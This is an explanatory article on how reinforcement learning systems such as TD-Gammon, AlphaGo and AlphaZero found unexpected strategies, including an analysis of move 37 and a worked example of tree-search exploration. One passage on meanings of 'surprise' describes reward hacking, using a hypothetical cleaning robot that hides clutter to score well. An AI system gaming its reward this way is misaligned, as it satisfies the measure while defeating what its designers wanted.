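# Unexpected strategies and capabilities from reinforcement learning in games and science

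## What the systems are and what it means for them to surprise

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have used it to build programs for backgammon, Go, chess and other games, and later for problems in mathematics and engineering. Some of these programs have played moves or found methods that neither their developers nor experts in the field expected. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system often discussed alongside them, instead learned by supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the correct answer.

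The best-known case dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from a young age to make this type of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled in an interview that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, reprints the interview. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers that the colleague narrating the match stopped, and then spent some time trying to work out why the program had chosen the move.

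### How the programs learn and choose moves

AlphaGo's design contains most of the parts that recur in later systems. One is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy by supervised learning. They adjusted a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters) to predict the human player's next move in 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions outside its training data.

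In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. Training a system against copies of itself is called self-play. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

AlphaGo also needed a value estimate, a prediction of the final result from a given position. The developers first trained a second network on complete human games, but it memorised the outcomes of those games and did poorly on new ones. So they had the improved policy play itself, took 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained the network to predict who had won.

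AlphaGo chose each move with a tree search that used both networks to look ahead through possible continuations. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each line follows moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have scored well in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a position new to the search, the program scores that position and counts the score towards every move that led there. AlphaGo's score combined the value estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. When the simulations stop, the program plays the most visited move. A move's prior probability is its probability under the policy before any search. A move with a low prior gets few visits at first but gets more if it scores well, so the program can end up playing a move that its policy rated as improbable.

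The published version of AlphaGo took its prior probabilities from the network that imitated people. The self-play network was the stronger player, but the search worked better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

A year later DeepMind removed human games from the training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. One network supplied both the policy and the value estimate, and the tree search became part of the training. At every position in self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a better move than the policy alone would have picked. Training then moved the policy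 towards the search's choices and the value estimate towards the actual winner, and the improved network made the next round of searches stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and called the result AlphaZero. "General" in the title describes the training procedure. They trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

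### Ten systems compared

The systems differ a good deal in how they were trained, though writers often group them together as descendants of AlphaGo or as "AI that discovers". These differences affect what a surprising result can show.

The oldest of the ten is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how its network was trained to bring each prediction of the result closer to the prediction one move later, and the last prediction closer to the real outcome. In Tesauro's first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. The famous versions, from 1.0 onwards, also received features he had designed by hand to encode expert concepts.

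Libratus, the program that beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, is a borderline case. Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network-based agent. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, call their approach game-theoretic in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The program computed a "blueprint" strategy from a simplified version of poker, then solved the later parts of a hand in finer detail during play. The developers' description is the better guide to how the program worked. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where they built Libratus, a third module analysed the opponents' bet sizes during the match to find holes in the blueprint.

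Two systems apply the AlphaZero method to mathematics. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe AlphaTensor, which treats the search for a matrix multiplication procedure as a one-player game with a penalty for every step. They also trained the network to imitate solved examples, which they generated by working backwards from random solutions, so the examples contained no human algorithms. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean so that software can check every step, depends much more on human work. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report training it first on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs, and finally by reinforcement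 learning.

This comparison includes AlphaFold 2 and FunSearch because people often name them with the other systems. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a network on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. They improved it by adding its most confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences to the training data. Its training involved no game or reward. FunSearch is an evolutionary search. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired a language model with a scoring program. The model writes variations on the best programs so far, the scorer runs them, and the high-scoring ones become material for the next round. This process improves the stock of programs without changing the language model.

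| System | Training signal | Human data | Search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Successive predictions and final results in self-play | No game records; hand-made features from version 1.0 | Two half-moves ahead, from version 2.0 | Tesauro |
| AlphaGo | Imitation of human moves, then wins and losses in self-play | 30 million positions from human games | Monte Carlo tree search during play | Silver and colleagues |
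| AlphaGo Zero | The search's own move choices, and wins and losses in self-play | None beyond the rules | Monte Carlo tree search in training and play | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | As AlphaGo Zero, with draws counted | None beyond the rules | Monte Carlo tree search in training and play | Silver and colleagues |
| Libratus | Computed solution of a simplified game | Opponents' bet sizes during the match | Solves later parts of a hand in real time | Brown and Sandholm |
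| AlphaTensor | Penalty per step, plus imitation of random synthetic examples | No human algorithms | Monte Carlo tree search | Fawzi and colleagues |
| AlphaProof | Imitation, then penalty per proof step with Lean as checker | Code and mathematical text, human proofs, about 1 million problems | Tree search over proof steps | Hubert and colleagues |
| AlphaFold 2 | Supervised learning on known structures and its own confident predictions | Structures from laboratory experiments | None; outputs atom coordinates directly | Jumper and colleagues |
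| FunSearch | None during the search; scores select programs | Language model pretrained on a large body of code | Evolutionary search over programs | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| Language model trained on checkable answers | Supervised learning on internet data, then reward on tasks such as mathematics and coding | Internet-scale data | Varies by system | Dharna and colleagues |

### Four meanings of "surprising"

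A result is surprising only relative to what somebody expected, so a report that a system surprised people is incomplete unless it identifies those people and what they expected. In the literature, "surprise" has at least four meanings.

Move 37 is a strategy new to experts. It went against a professional convention, which misled the people who knew it best. None of the developers seems to have foreseen that particular move. Yet Silver argued in the same interview that it "should come as no surprise" when self-play finds ideas unknown to people, because the process keeps whatever works against its current opponent and accumulates millions of small discoveries. On that view, the developers could have predicted that self-play would find something new, but not what it would find. However, he gave the interview in 2020, four years after the match.

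Other reports describe systems rediscovering known strategies without being taught them. During self-play, AlphaZero found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, and AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries. These rediscoveries teach a master nothing new about the game, and they mostly surprise developers. Tesauro thought his network was unlikely to learn anything sensible because training began with two random players, whose games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Yet it picked up elementary tactics within a few thousand games. AlphaGo Zero's developers were struck that it learned ladders late in training, since these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners are taught.

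Whether a strategy counts as new or rediscovered can depend on when the system ran. Dharna and colleagues describe a small reinforcement learning system, M-FOS, that found a way of extorting cooperation in repeated games which theorists had published only about a decade earlier. Had it run before then, the same behaviour would count as a machine discovery. The answer also depends on what human data the system had, which the table lists. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, so it clearly found its corner sequences itself. A language model trained on much of the internet may be repeating something from its training data. Romera-Paredes and colleagues address this concern for FunSearch by noting that its results on established open problems beat the best known ones, so no training text could have contained them.

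An unintended solution, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns the stated reward without doing what the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Such behaviour surprises the designers because they wrongly believed that the reward expressed what they wanted. The fault may lie in the reward itself or in a simulated environment with a bug or a missing rule. The robot's hiding places can be inventive without teaching anyone anything about tidying. The training process is still the same one that produced move 37, in which the algorithm reinforces behaviour that scores well.

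In the last meaning, a capability surprises forecasters by arriving earlier than they expected. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that experts had thought a program's victory over a professional on the full-sized Go board to be "at least a decade away". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the claim, as does Demis Hassabis, the company's head, in the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Because all three statements come from the organisation that built the program and leave the experts unnamed, they are weak evidence of what informed people predicted before the match. A predicted date recorded in advance would be much better evidence.

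### Hassabis's test of novelty

Silver concluded from move 37 that computers had "exhibited creativity". Lee Sedol, who had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis makes a more limited claim in his essay of 10 March 2026. He treats the move as a glimpse of creativity, but says that true invention requires more than a new strategy for Go, and that a system would have to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

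The distinction is between finding a good answer to a given problem and devising a worthwhile problem. All the results in the table are of the first kind. People wrote the rules of Go and chess, chose matrix multiplication as AlphaTensor's game, and supplied the function that scores FunSearch's programs. AlphaProof comes somewhat closer to devising problems, because for hard problems it trains on variants of the target that a language model generates. But those variants are meant to help it prove a theorem that people had already asked for.

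Hassabis's test is hard to apply because depth and elegance have no agreed measure, and he doesn't say who would judge them. A computer can easily invent rules, but people can tell how good a game is only after playing it for a long time. Most human research would also fail the test, since a mathematician who settles an old conjecture did not invent the question. Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, had its "own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. So a result can be useful and new to mathematics but still count as the lesser kind of novelty in his scheme.

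## Game records: new play in backgammon, Go and chess

A new move in a board game is easier to check than a new idea in most fields. Players record their games move by move, so anyone can test a program's choice years later with a stronger program. Such tests have confirmed some famous machine moves and found others weaker than their reputation suggested.

### TD-Gammon and the opening slot

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to the dice. Two checkers on one point block the opponent. The opponent can hit a checker standing alone and send it back to the start of the track.

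With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, the player normally uses the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point, then decides how to play the one. "Slotting" puts a lone checker on the 5-point, a valuable blocking point, in the hope of covering it next turn. "Splitting" moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward a single point, which gains less but risks little.

TD-Gammon split, which was an old play but new to the experts of its day. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that experts had slotted almost without exception for 30 years. According to *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006), splitting had been the accepted play with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Slotting took over when chess players came into the game and began to build long blockades. By the end of the 1970s, a player could get through a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with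 these rolls.

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis in a 1992 magazine article. The article included a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Splitting had the better average result. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments. According to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

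That was probably an overstatement. In the same month, a reader of Tesauro's article asked on an internet newsgroup whether experts had really changed their minds. Kit Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, replied that slotting and splitting were still the two most common plays with 2-1 and seemed about equal. He thought splitting was clearly better with 4-1 and a bit better with 5-1. Woolsey was one of the highest-rated players in the world and had analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games.

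Some leading players also had a good reason to distrust the rollouts. When the opponent hits a slotted checker, the slotting player often ends up in a back game, holding points in the opponent's home board and waiting for a late chance to hit. The early programs played back games badly, so their rollouts would make slotting look worse than it was, however many games they included. Tesauro reported that experts trusted even intermediate programs' rollouts in most normal positions "without too much contact", but back games involve a great deal of contact.

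Better programs eventually made it possible to test the objection. A review of one of them, *Snowie 4*, reported that it favoured the slot with 2-1, which rollouts by earlier programs had never done. The program's developers had greatly improved its handling of back games. In early 2006, *Rollouts of Opening Moves* gave results from GNU Backgammon, which had played out each of the main candidate moves 46,656 times. The figures below are average points won per game, without the doubling cube that players use to raise the stakes.

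| Opening roll | Woolsey, 1995 | Slot, GNU Backgammon | Split, GNU Backgammon | Robertie, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | About equal | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot |
| 4-1 | Split clearly better | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split |
| 5-1 | Split a bit better | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, narrowly |

On this evidence, TD-Gammon was right about two of the three rolls and the experts were right about the other. The gaps are tiny, less than one point per hundred games. Robertie calls the 4-1 slot wrong by a substantial margin and the 5-1 slot a reasonable alternative, although GNU Backgammon's estimate of the gap was 0.0087 for both.

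Robertie attributes the difference between the rolls to where the other checker lands. With 4-1 it reaches the 9-point, and 30 of the 36 possible next rolls then make a good blocking point, so the player doesn't need to risk a slot. With 2-1 it reaches the 11-point, where it helps much less. Many players drew a cruder lesson from the programs and, according to The Gammon Press, stopped slotting in the middle game even when it was a strong play.

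A larger disagreement concerned a position from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used two of the fours to hit an enemy checker and make a point, and the other two to build a block on his 7-point. Three world-class commentators approved of the play. TD-Gammon chose the same first half but used the last two fours to advance Sylvester's rear pair from the 21-point to the 17-point. Traditional theory rated the 21-point the better defensive position. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own choice scored nearly a tenth of a point higher, roughly ten times the largest gap in the table. Tesauro wrote that most experts accepted the result, but it comes only from TD-Gammon's own rollout, whereas several programs have tested the opening rolls.

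TD-Gammon changed how the best human players opened the game, although it was no stronger than they were at the time. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point. Woolsey thought that its judgement was far better than his own in vague positions, but that its technique was worse where a person could calculate. Experts could thus learn from a program in one part of the game and still see its errors in another.

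### The position at move 37

At move 36 in the second game of the 2016 match, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge of the board. AlphaGo, playing Black, replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally beside Lee's and one line closer to the centre. A shoulder hit presses the opposing stone towards the edge, so the opponent takes territory along the side while the attacker gains strength facing the middle.

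Players regard pressing a stone on the third line as a fair trade of territory for influence, meaning the effect of stones on the area around them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a proverb that assigns territory to the third line and influence to the fourth. AlphaGo pressed a stone that was already on the fourth line, which offered Lee a wider strip of territory than convention allowed.

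The shoulder hit also supported other stones. On the day of the game, Anders Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that AlphaGo had made an odd exchange at move 15, which players usually leave until much later. Move 29 built on that exchange, and the shoulder hit made the stones work together. AlphaGo finished with 10 points of territory there.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, was commentating in English. A viewer recalls in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently because he assumed an input error. Redmond later called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, found it odd at first and then beautiful. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

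Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that everyone in the London office knew something unexpected had happened, but many of DeepMind's own staff could not explain the move. They spent the next hour or two debating what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot adds that he did not grasp how unusual the move was until he saw the public reaction. Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the middle of the game, when, as American Go E-Journal reported, the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

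### What "one in ten thousand" measures

According to a speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated "just a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting that move". People often repeat the number as if it measured how hard the move was to find, or how unlikely AlphaGo was to play it.

The policy network trained to imitate human players estimated the probability of the shoulder hit in this position at about 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. The position had probably never occurred before, so the network was generalising from other positions, and its errors for very rare moves could be large. Its training games also came mostly from strong amateurs, so the estimate is an indirect guide to what a professional would do.

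A terrible move can be as improbable as a brilliant one, so the estimate doesn't measure quality either. AlphaGo played the shoulder hit because the move did well in the tree search, and a good search result can outweigh a low prior probability.

KataGo is a later and stronger Go program. A participant in the same online discussion, who identifies himself as its main developer, reports that a recent version of its policy gives the shoulder hit a probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. The two policies estimate different things, however, because AlphaGo's predicted human moves while KataGo's learned from the program's own play. KataGo's figure suggests that a network can learn to rate the move as a natural choice, so finding it does not require a deep search.

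### How good the move was

David Silver said that the shoulder hit "ended up winning the game". Later analysis suggests it mattered less. KataGo's developer reports that modern programs' evaluations of the game change little over this move and the next two or three. He thinks Lee's answer was fine and that both players had other options about as good. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game in 2016, had praised Lee's reply and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame.

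Another participant in the discussion says that stronger programs rate the move very good but not optimal. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. The two accounts are consistent if the extra exchange helps slightly, because playing the shoulder hit at once would then be slightly inaccurate even though the idea is sound. Neither account gives the programs' evaluations, and KataGo's choice of move can change between versions and with the length of the search.

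The developer also argues that the move was difficult because it required judging whether the resulting shapes would help 50 or 100 moves later. He disputes the common view that it was found by calculating further than people can, since no sharp tactical fight depended on it and the sequences that followed were easy to see. He considers broad judgement of this kind the greatest strength of Go programs and precise calculation in sharp fights their weakest area. Woolsey described TD-Gammon in much the same way about 30 years earlier.

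### New openings and AlphaGo Zero

Other computer moves have had a much bigger effect on professional Go, according to Baker and Fan, who wrote for AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, a year after the match. They describe several in the opening. One is an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from two edges cross. The invader secures the corner immediately, but players had long rejected the textbook sequence so early in a game because it gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the standard exchanges, which made its corner a little less secure but gave the opponent only moderate influence.

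In another game, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which is proverbially associated with defeat. The stones enclosed only 4 points of territory, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence from above and below until it had a winning position. Baker and Fan worked with the program and chose the examples, so their sample is not neutral. But they report that the corner patterns recurred across games, which is better evidence of a strategy than a single move.

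AlphaGo started from human games, so its openings could have been variations on what it copied. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which rules out that explanation. Silver and colleagues tracked its corner play over a three-day training run. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was weak. After 47 hours, it was a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play, and the program later switched to a variation that people had not known. In full games, the program chased captures like a beginner at 3 hours, and by 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive.

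In the interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver describes a similar pattern in a longer run of 40 days. He says AlphaGo Zero found the human corner sequences, then began to drop some of them, such as the knight's move pincer, for its own. Silver claims that the program discovered all the sequences people played, but the AlphaGo Zero paper illustrates only five of them. The run comprised 29 million games, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger successor to the version that played Lee, by 89 games to 11.

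A program may stop playing a sequence in self-play because it has learned a good answer to it. People may not know that answer, so the sequence may still work well for them. The 100 to 0 result against the 2016 version does not show whether a dropped sequence is bad either, because it measures the strength of a whole program and not the value of one corner sequence. Redmond, reviewing a game from that match for American Go E-Journal, noticed AlphaGo Zero's strong preference for the 3-3 points. It took territory early and then reduced the large areas that its opponent had sketched out, a method some young professionals had already adopted.

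### AlphaZero against Stockfish

When AlphaZero's chess results were first reported, people argued about the match before they argued about the moves. In their 2017 paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and drew the other 72. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000.

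Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the conditions made the score hard to interpret. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, which its developers had designed it to do. Stockfish also had too little memory for the number of processor threads it was using, and the version was a year old.

The journal *Science* published an expanded version of the paper in December 2018 with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish's configuration was based on the one used in a leading computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which gave it 57% of the points, compared with 64% in the first match. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of openings. These results answer the main objections, although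 DeepMind again ran the matches itself.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's chess games for their 2019 book *Game Changer*. They describe how AlphaZero often advanced a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, until it stood close to the enemy king. There the pawn took away the king's escape squares and often remained a danger into the endgame. They also describe long-term sacrifices, in which AlphaZero gave up a pawn or more with no immediate way to win the material back, in return for active pieces or a position where the opponent's pieces could hardly move.

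Both habits appear in a game from the first match that chess writers call the "immortal zugzwang" (zugzwang is a position in which any move makes matters worse). AlphaZero, playing White, offered a pawn on move 6 in a gambit grandmasters already knew. By move 42 its rook's pawn had reached h6, beside Stockfish's king. Stockfish's queen captured a pawn two moves later and then had to retreat to the corner at h8. AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight and put its other rook on f6, which blocked the queen's diagonal. Stockfish still had plenty of pieces but soon ran out of useful moves. On move 56 it gave up its queen for a rook, and it lost four moves later.

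The opening sacrifice was already known before AlphaZero, and human masters had pushed rook's pawns before. Sadler and Regan were impressed by how often AlphaZero did such things and how long it would play on before benefiting from them. The game illustrates the style well, but it comes from the match whose conditions Romstad criticised, and the 1,000-game match is much better evidence that the style works.

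### From the move to the reason

A game record shows which moves a program played and what happened afterwards, but not why the program chose them. To infer the reason, observers have to assume something about the program's aim, and professionals sometimes assumed wrongly. Late in the game with the shoulder hit, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance. AlphaGo chose moves for the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. A player who counts territory would see a move that gives away points as an error, even if it makes a narrow win safer.

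Evaluations made during play help a little. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reports that DeepMind released commentaries by three professionals, with AlphaGo's assessments from the games. These assessments can show when AlphaGo estimated that it was likely to win, but a probability does not identify the features of the board that produced it, and it may be inaccurate. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, a larger error than the difference between a good play and a master's play. The program still ranked moves reliably because the positions it compared were so similar that it misjudged them all by about the same amount.

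Winning a game does not prove that the winner's moves were good, and people can still find better moves than the program. Lee did so with move 78 of the fourth game, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* says AlphaGo followed it with a mistake. Even a good move may depend partly on luck in training. Kat Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that a second training run on the same human games might never have explored moves like move 37 in self-play, and so might not have learned their value. The record of one match cannot rule that out. KataGo provides a partial check, because other developers trained it separately and it arrived at the same shoulder hit.

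## Theory: how self-play and search can leave human practice

AlphaGo played the shoulder hit at move 37 even though the policy it had learned from human games gave that move a probability of about one in ten thousand. A short formula in the tree search explains how that could happen. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero added a training loop that feeds each search's results back into the policy, so these programs could move far from their starting point in small steps. The same mathematics explains how a program can miss a good move.

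### The selection rule

For every legal move *a* in a position, the search keeps three numbers. P(a) is the move's prior probability. N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far, and Q(a) is the average score those simulations returned. When a new simulation reaches the position, the program follows the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

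Here N is the total number of simulations through the position, across all moves, and c is a constant that the developers choose. A larger c makes the program spend more simulations on moves it has hardly examined.

Q(a) favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, initially proportional to the prior. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. The more often the search visits a move, the more that move's selection depends on its results. The search also eventually tries any neglected move, unless its prior is exactly zero.

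In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, P came from the network that imitated human players. Q gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the results of fast playouts. The playouts used a much simpler policy, which also came from human games. The value network was trained on self-play games, and Silver and colleagues found that it worked better in AlphaGo than a value estimate derived from the imitation network. Human games therefore determined which moves AlphaGo examined first and influenced half of each score, while self-play supplied the other half.

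The value network's training data probably helped the program handle unusual moves. In each game, the imitation network played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. Only the position immediately after the random move went into the training set, labelled with the eventual winner. The developers did this to get more varied positions, but it also trained the network to judge the board after moves that few people would consider.

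### A worked example

Suppose that values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) and that c is 5. Move A has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.50. Move B is better, with a value of 0.60, but its prior is only 0.0001. For simplicity, ignore all other moves and assume that every simulation returns the move's true value.

The program also needs a value for a move it has never tried. If it assumes 0.50, the two moves start with the same Q and differ only in their bonuses. A's bonus is much larger at first, so the search spends every simulation on A. After N simulations, A's total is 0.50 + 2.5√N / (1 + N), which falls as N grows, while B's total is 0.50 + 0.0005√N, which rises. The totals are equal at about 5,000 simulations, when both are close to 0.535.

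The search then tries B for the first time and gets back 0.60. That puts B well ahead, so the search runs only B for now. By 10,000 simulations, each move has about half of the visits. Soon afterwards B becomes the most visited move, which is the one the program plays. The search does not return to A until about 40,000 simulations.

If the search stopped at 8,000 simulations, A would still have 5,000 visits to B's 3,000, and the program would play A, the worse move. AlphaGo's developers chose moves by visits because an average based on a few simulations can be misleadingly high. They also made the program search longer when the most visited move did not have the highest value, which would help in this case.

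If the program instead gives an untried move a value of 0, B's bonus has to make up the whole gap of 0.50, which takes about a million simulations.

| Assumed value of an untried move | c | Prior of B | Simulations before the first try of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.0001 | about 5,000 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | about 5,000 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | about 500 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.0001 | about 1 million |
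| 0 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | about 4 million |
| 0 | 5 | 0.001 | about 11,000 |

B is equally good in every row, but the time the search takes to discover this varies. If B's starting value equals A's, that time depends only on the ratio of the two priors, not on c. If B's starting value is 0, halving c makes the search take four times as long, because the bonus grows with the square root of N. Discovery therefore depends on the search settings as well as the quality of the move, so a program's failure to play a move is weak evidence that the move is bad.

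Luck also affects a new move's first score, which could be far from the move's true value because each of AlphaGo's playouts ended in a win or a loss. If B's first score were the average of its value estimate, 0.60, and a lost playout, counted as 0, B would score 0.30. With the settings in the first row of the table, the search would not try B again until about 660,000 simulations. This would happen often, since a move worth 0.60 loses about 40% of its playouts.

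The example is simpler than the real program. AlphaGo scored positions from −1 to +1, and its published c of 5 on that scale corresponds to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. New moves started with no visits and a total value of zero, but Silver and colleagues do not explicitly state what average value the program used for them. If it used zero, an untried move counted as an even game, which is 0.50 in the example, and the rows that start at 0.50 are the closer match.

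Under that convention, a program that is already winning is slower to try new moves. If A were worth 0.55 and untried moves still started at 0.50, the search would first try B after about 19,000 simulations. AlphaGo also rescaled the imitation network's probabilities before using them, so the prior in the formula at move 37 was probably not exactly 0.0001. The paper came out about six weeks before the match with Lee, so the settings used in the match may also have differed.

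### How one find leads to the next

In the 2016 design, a discovery made during a game did not change the policy, so if the same position came up in another game, the search would start again from the same human-based prior. AlphaGo Zero's policy, by contrast, learned from its searches.

Suppose a search has finished and a move received 30% of the visits. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy gives that move a probability closer to 30% in that position. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make small as

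(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network parameters. The result of the game is z, and v is the network's prediction of it, so the squared term shrinks as the prediction improves. For each move, π(a) is its share of the visits and p(a) is its probability under the policy. The sum over all moves makes the total smallest when the policy matches the visit shares.

This method works only if the search recommends better moves than the policy does alone. In tests of the 2016 program, the imitation policy had an Elo rating of 1,517 without any search, while the full program, which used that policy to guide a search, reached 2,890. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games, so with a lead this large the full program should win practically every game. When the developers replaced the policy network in the search with a much simpler one, the rating fell to 2,077,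 so the search also depended heavily on good suggestions from the policy.

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. In the worked example, that is far too few to reach B, even with the more favourable starting value. The developers therefore added random noise to the prior probabilities at the start of each search. For Go, they chose a setting that, in any one search, adds a lot to the probabilities of a few moves and almost nothing to the rest.

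Suppose the noise raises B's prior from 0.0001 to 0.01 and everything else stays as in the table's first row. The search now first tries B after about 50 simulations and gives it about 150 of the 800 visits. This makes the training target for B 19%, nearly 2,000 times its original prior. If A and B were the only moves and the policy matched each new target exactly, the next three searches would give B about 31%, 45% and 59% of the visits without any more noise. Real training is slower because each position changes the network only slightly, and the same network has to serve every other position.

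B's higher prior also sends more simulations through the positions that follow B, so the program can find good continuations that it previously had no reason to examine. In training games, AlphaZero chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count, instead of always taking the most visited one. It would therefore play B in some games, and the results would train its value estimates for the positions that followed. A strategy that needs several unusual moves in a row can develop this way, even though the chance of playing them all at random is tiny.

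Most random suggestions are bad. When a few visits to one produce poor scores, the search spends its remaining simulations elsewhere. Without search to filter out bad suggestions, the noise would mainly teach the policy to play worse.

The search can still be wrong, because it relies on the network's own value estimates. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the effect of errors in these estimates. Traditional chess programs evaluate a position by assuming that each side plays its best move, which can carry the largest error in the search tree back to the current position. Monte Carlo tree search averages the estimates for many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel. Averaging helps little if the network consistently overrates or underrates a whole type of position.

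AlphaGo Zero also tested each newly trained version against the best earlier one, and used the new version to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually, yet it won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The test was therefore not essential, but the match cannot isolate its effect because the two programs also differed in other ways.

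Search also simplifies a problem that slows learning from results. When the 2016 self-play network won a game, training made all of its moves in that game more likely, including the mistakes, so good moves would gain on bad ones only over many games. Tree search provides a separate target at every move, a contrast drawn in the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo. A search with bad value estimates can recommend a worse move, so the introduction's description of the search's suggestion as "strictly better" is too strong. But even an imperfect target for each move provides much more information than a single result for the whole game.

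Jang says he has long found it mysterious that a network with about ten layers can capture the result of such a deep search. The training loop partly explains this, because the network never has to learn the whole search at once. In each round, it learns to predict how a modest search would improve its current output, and the next search starts from the updated network.

### Opponents of matching strength

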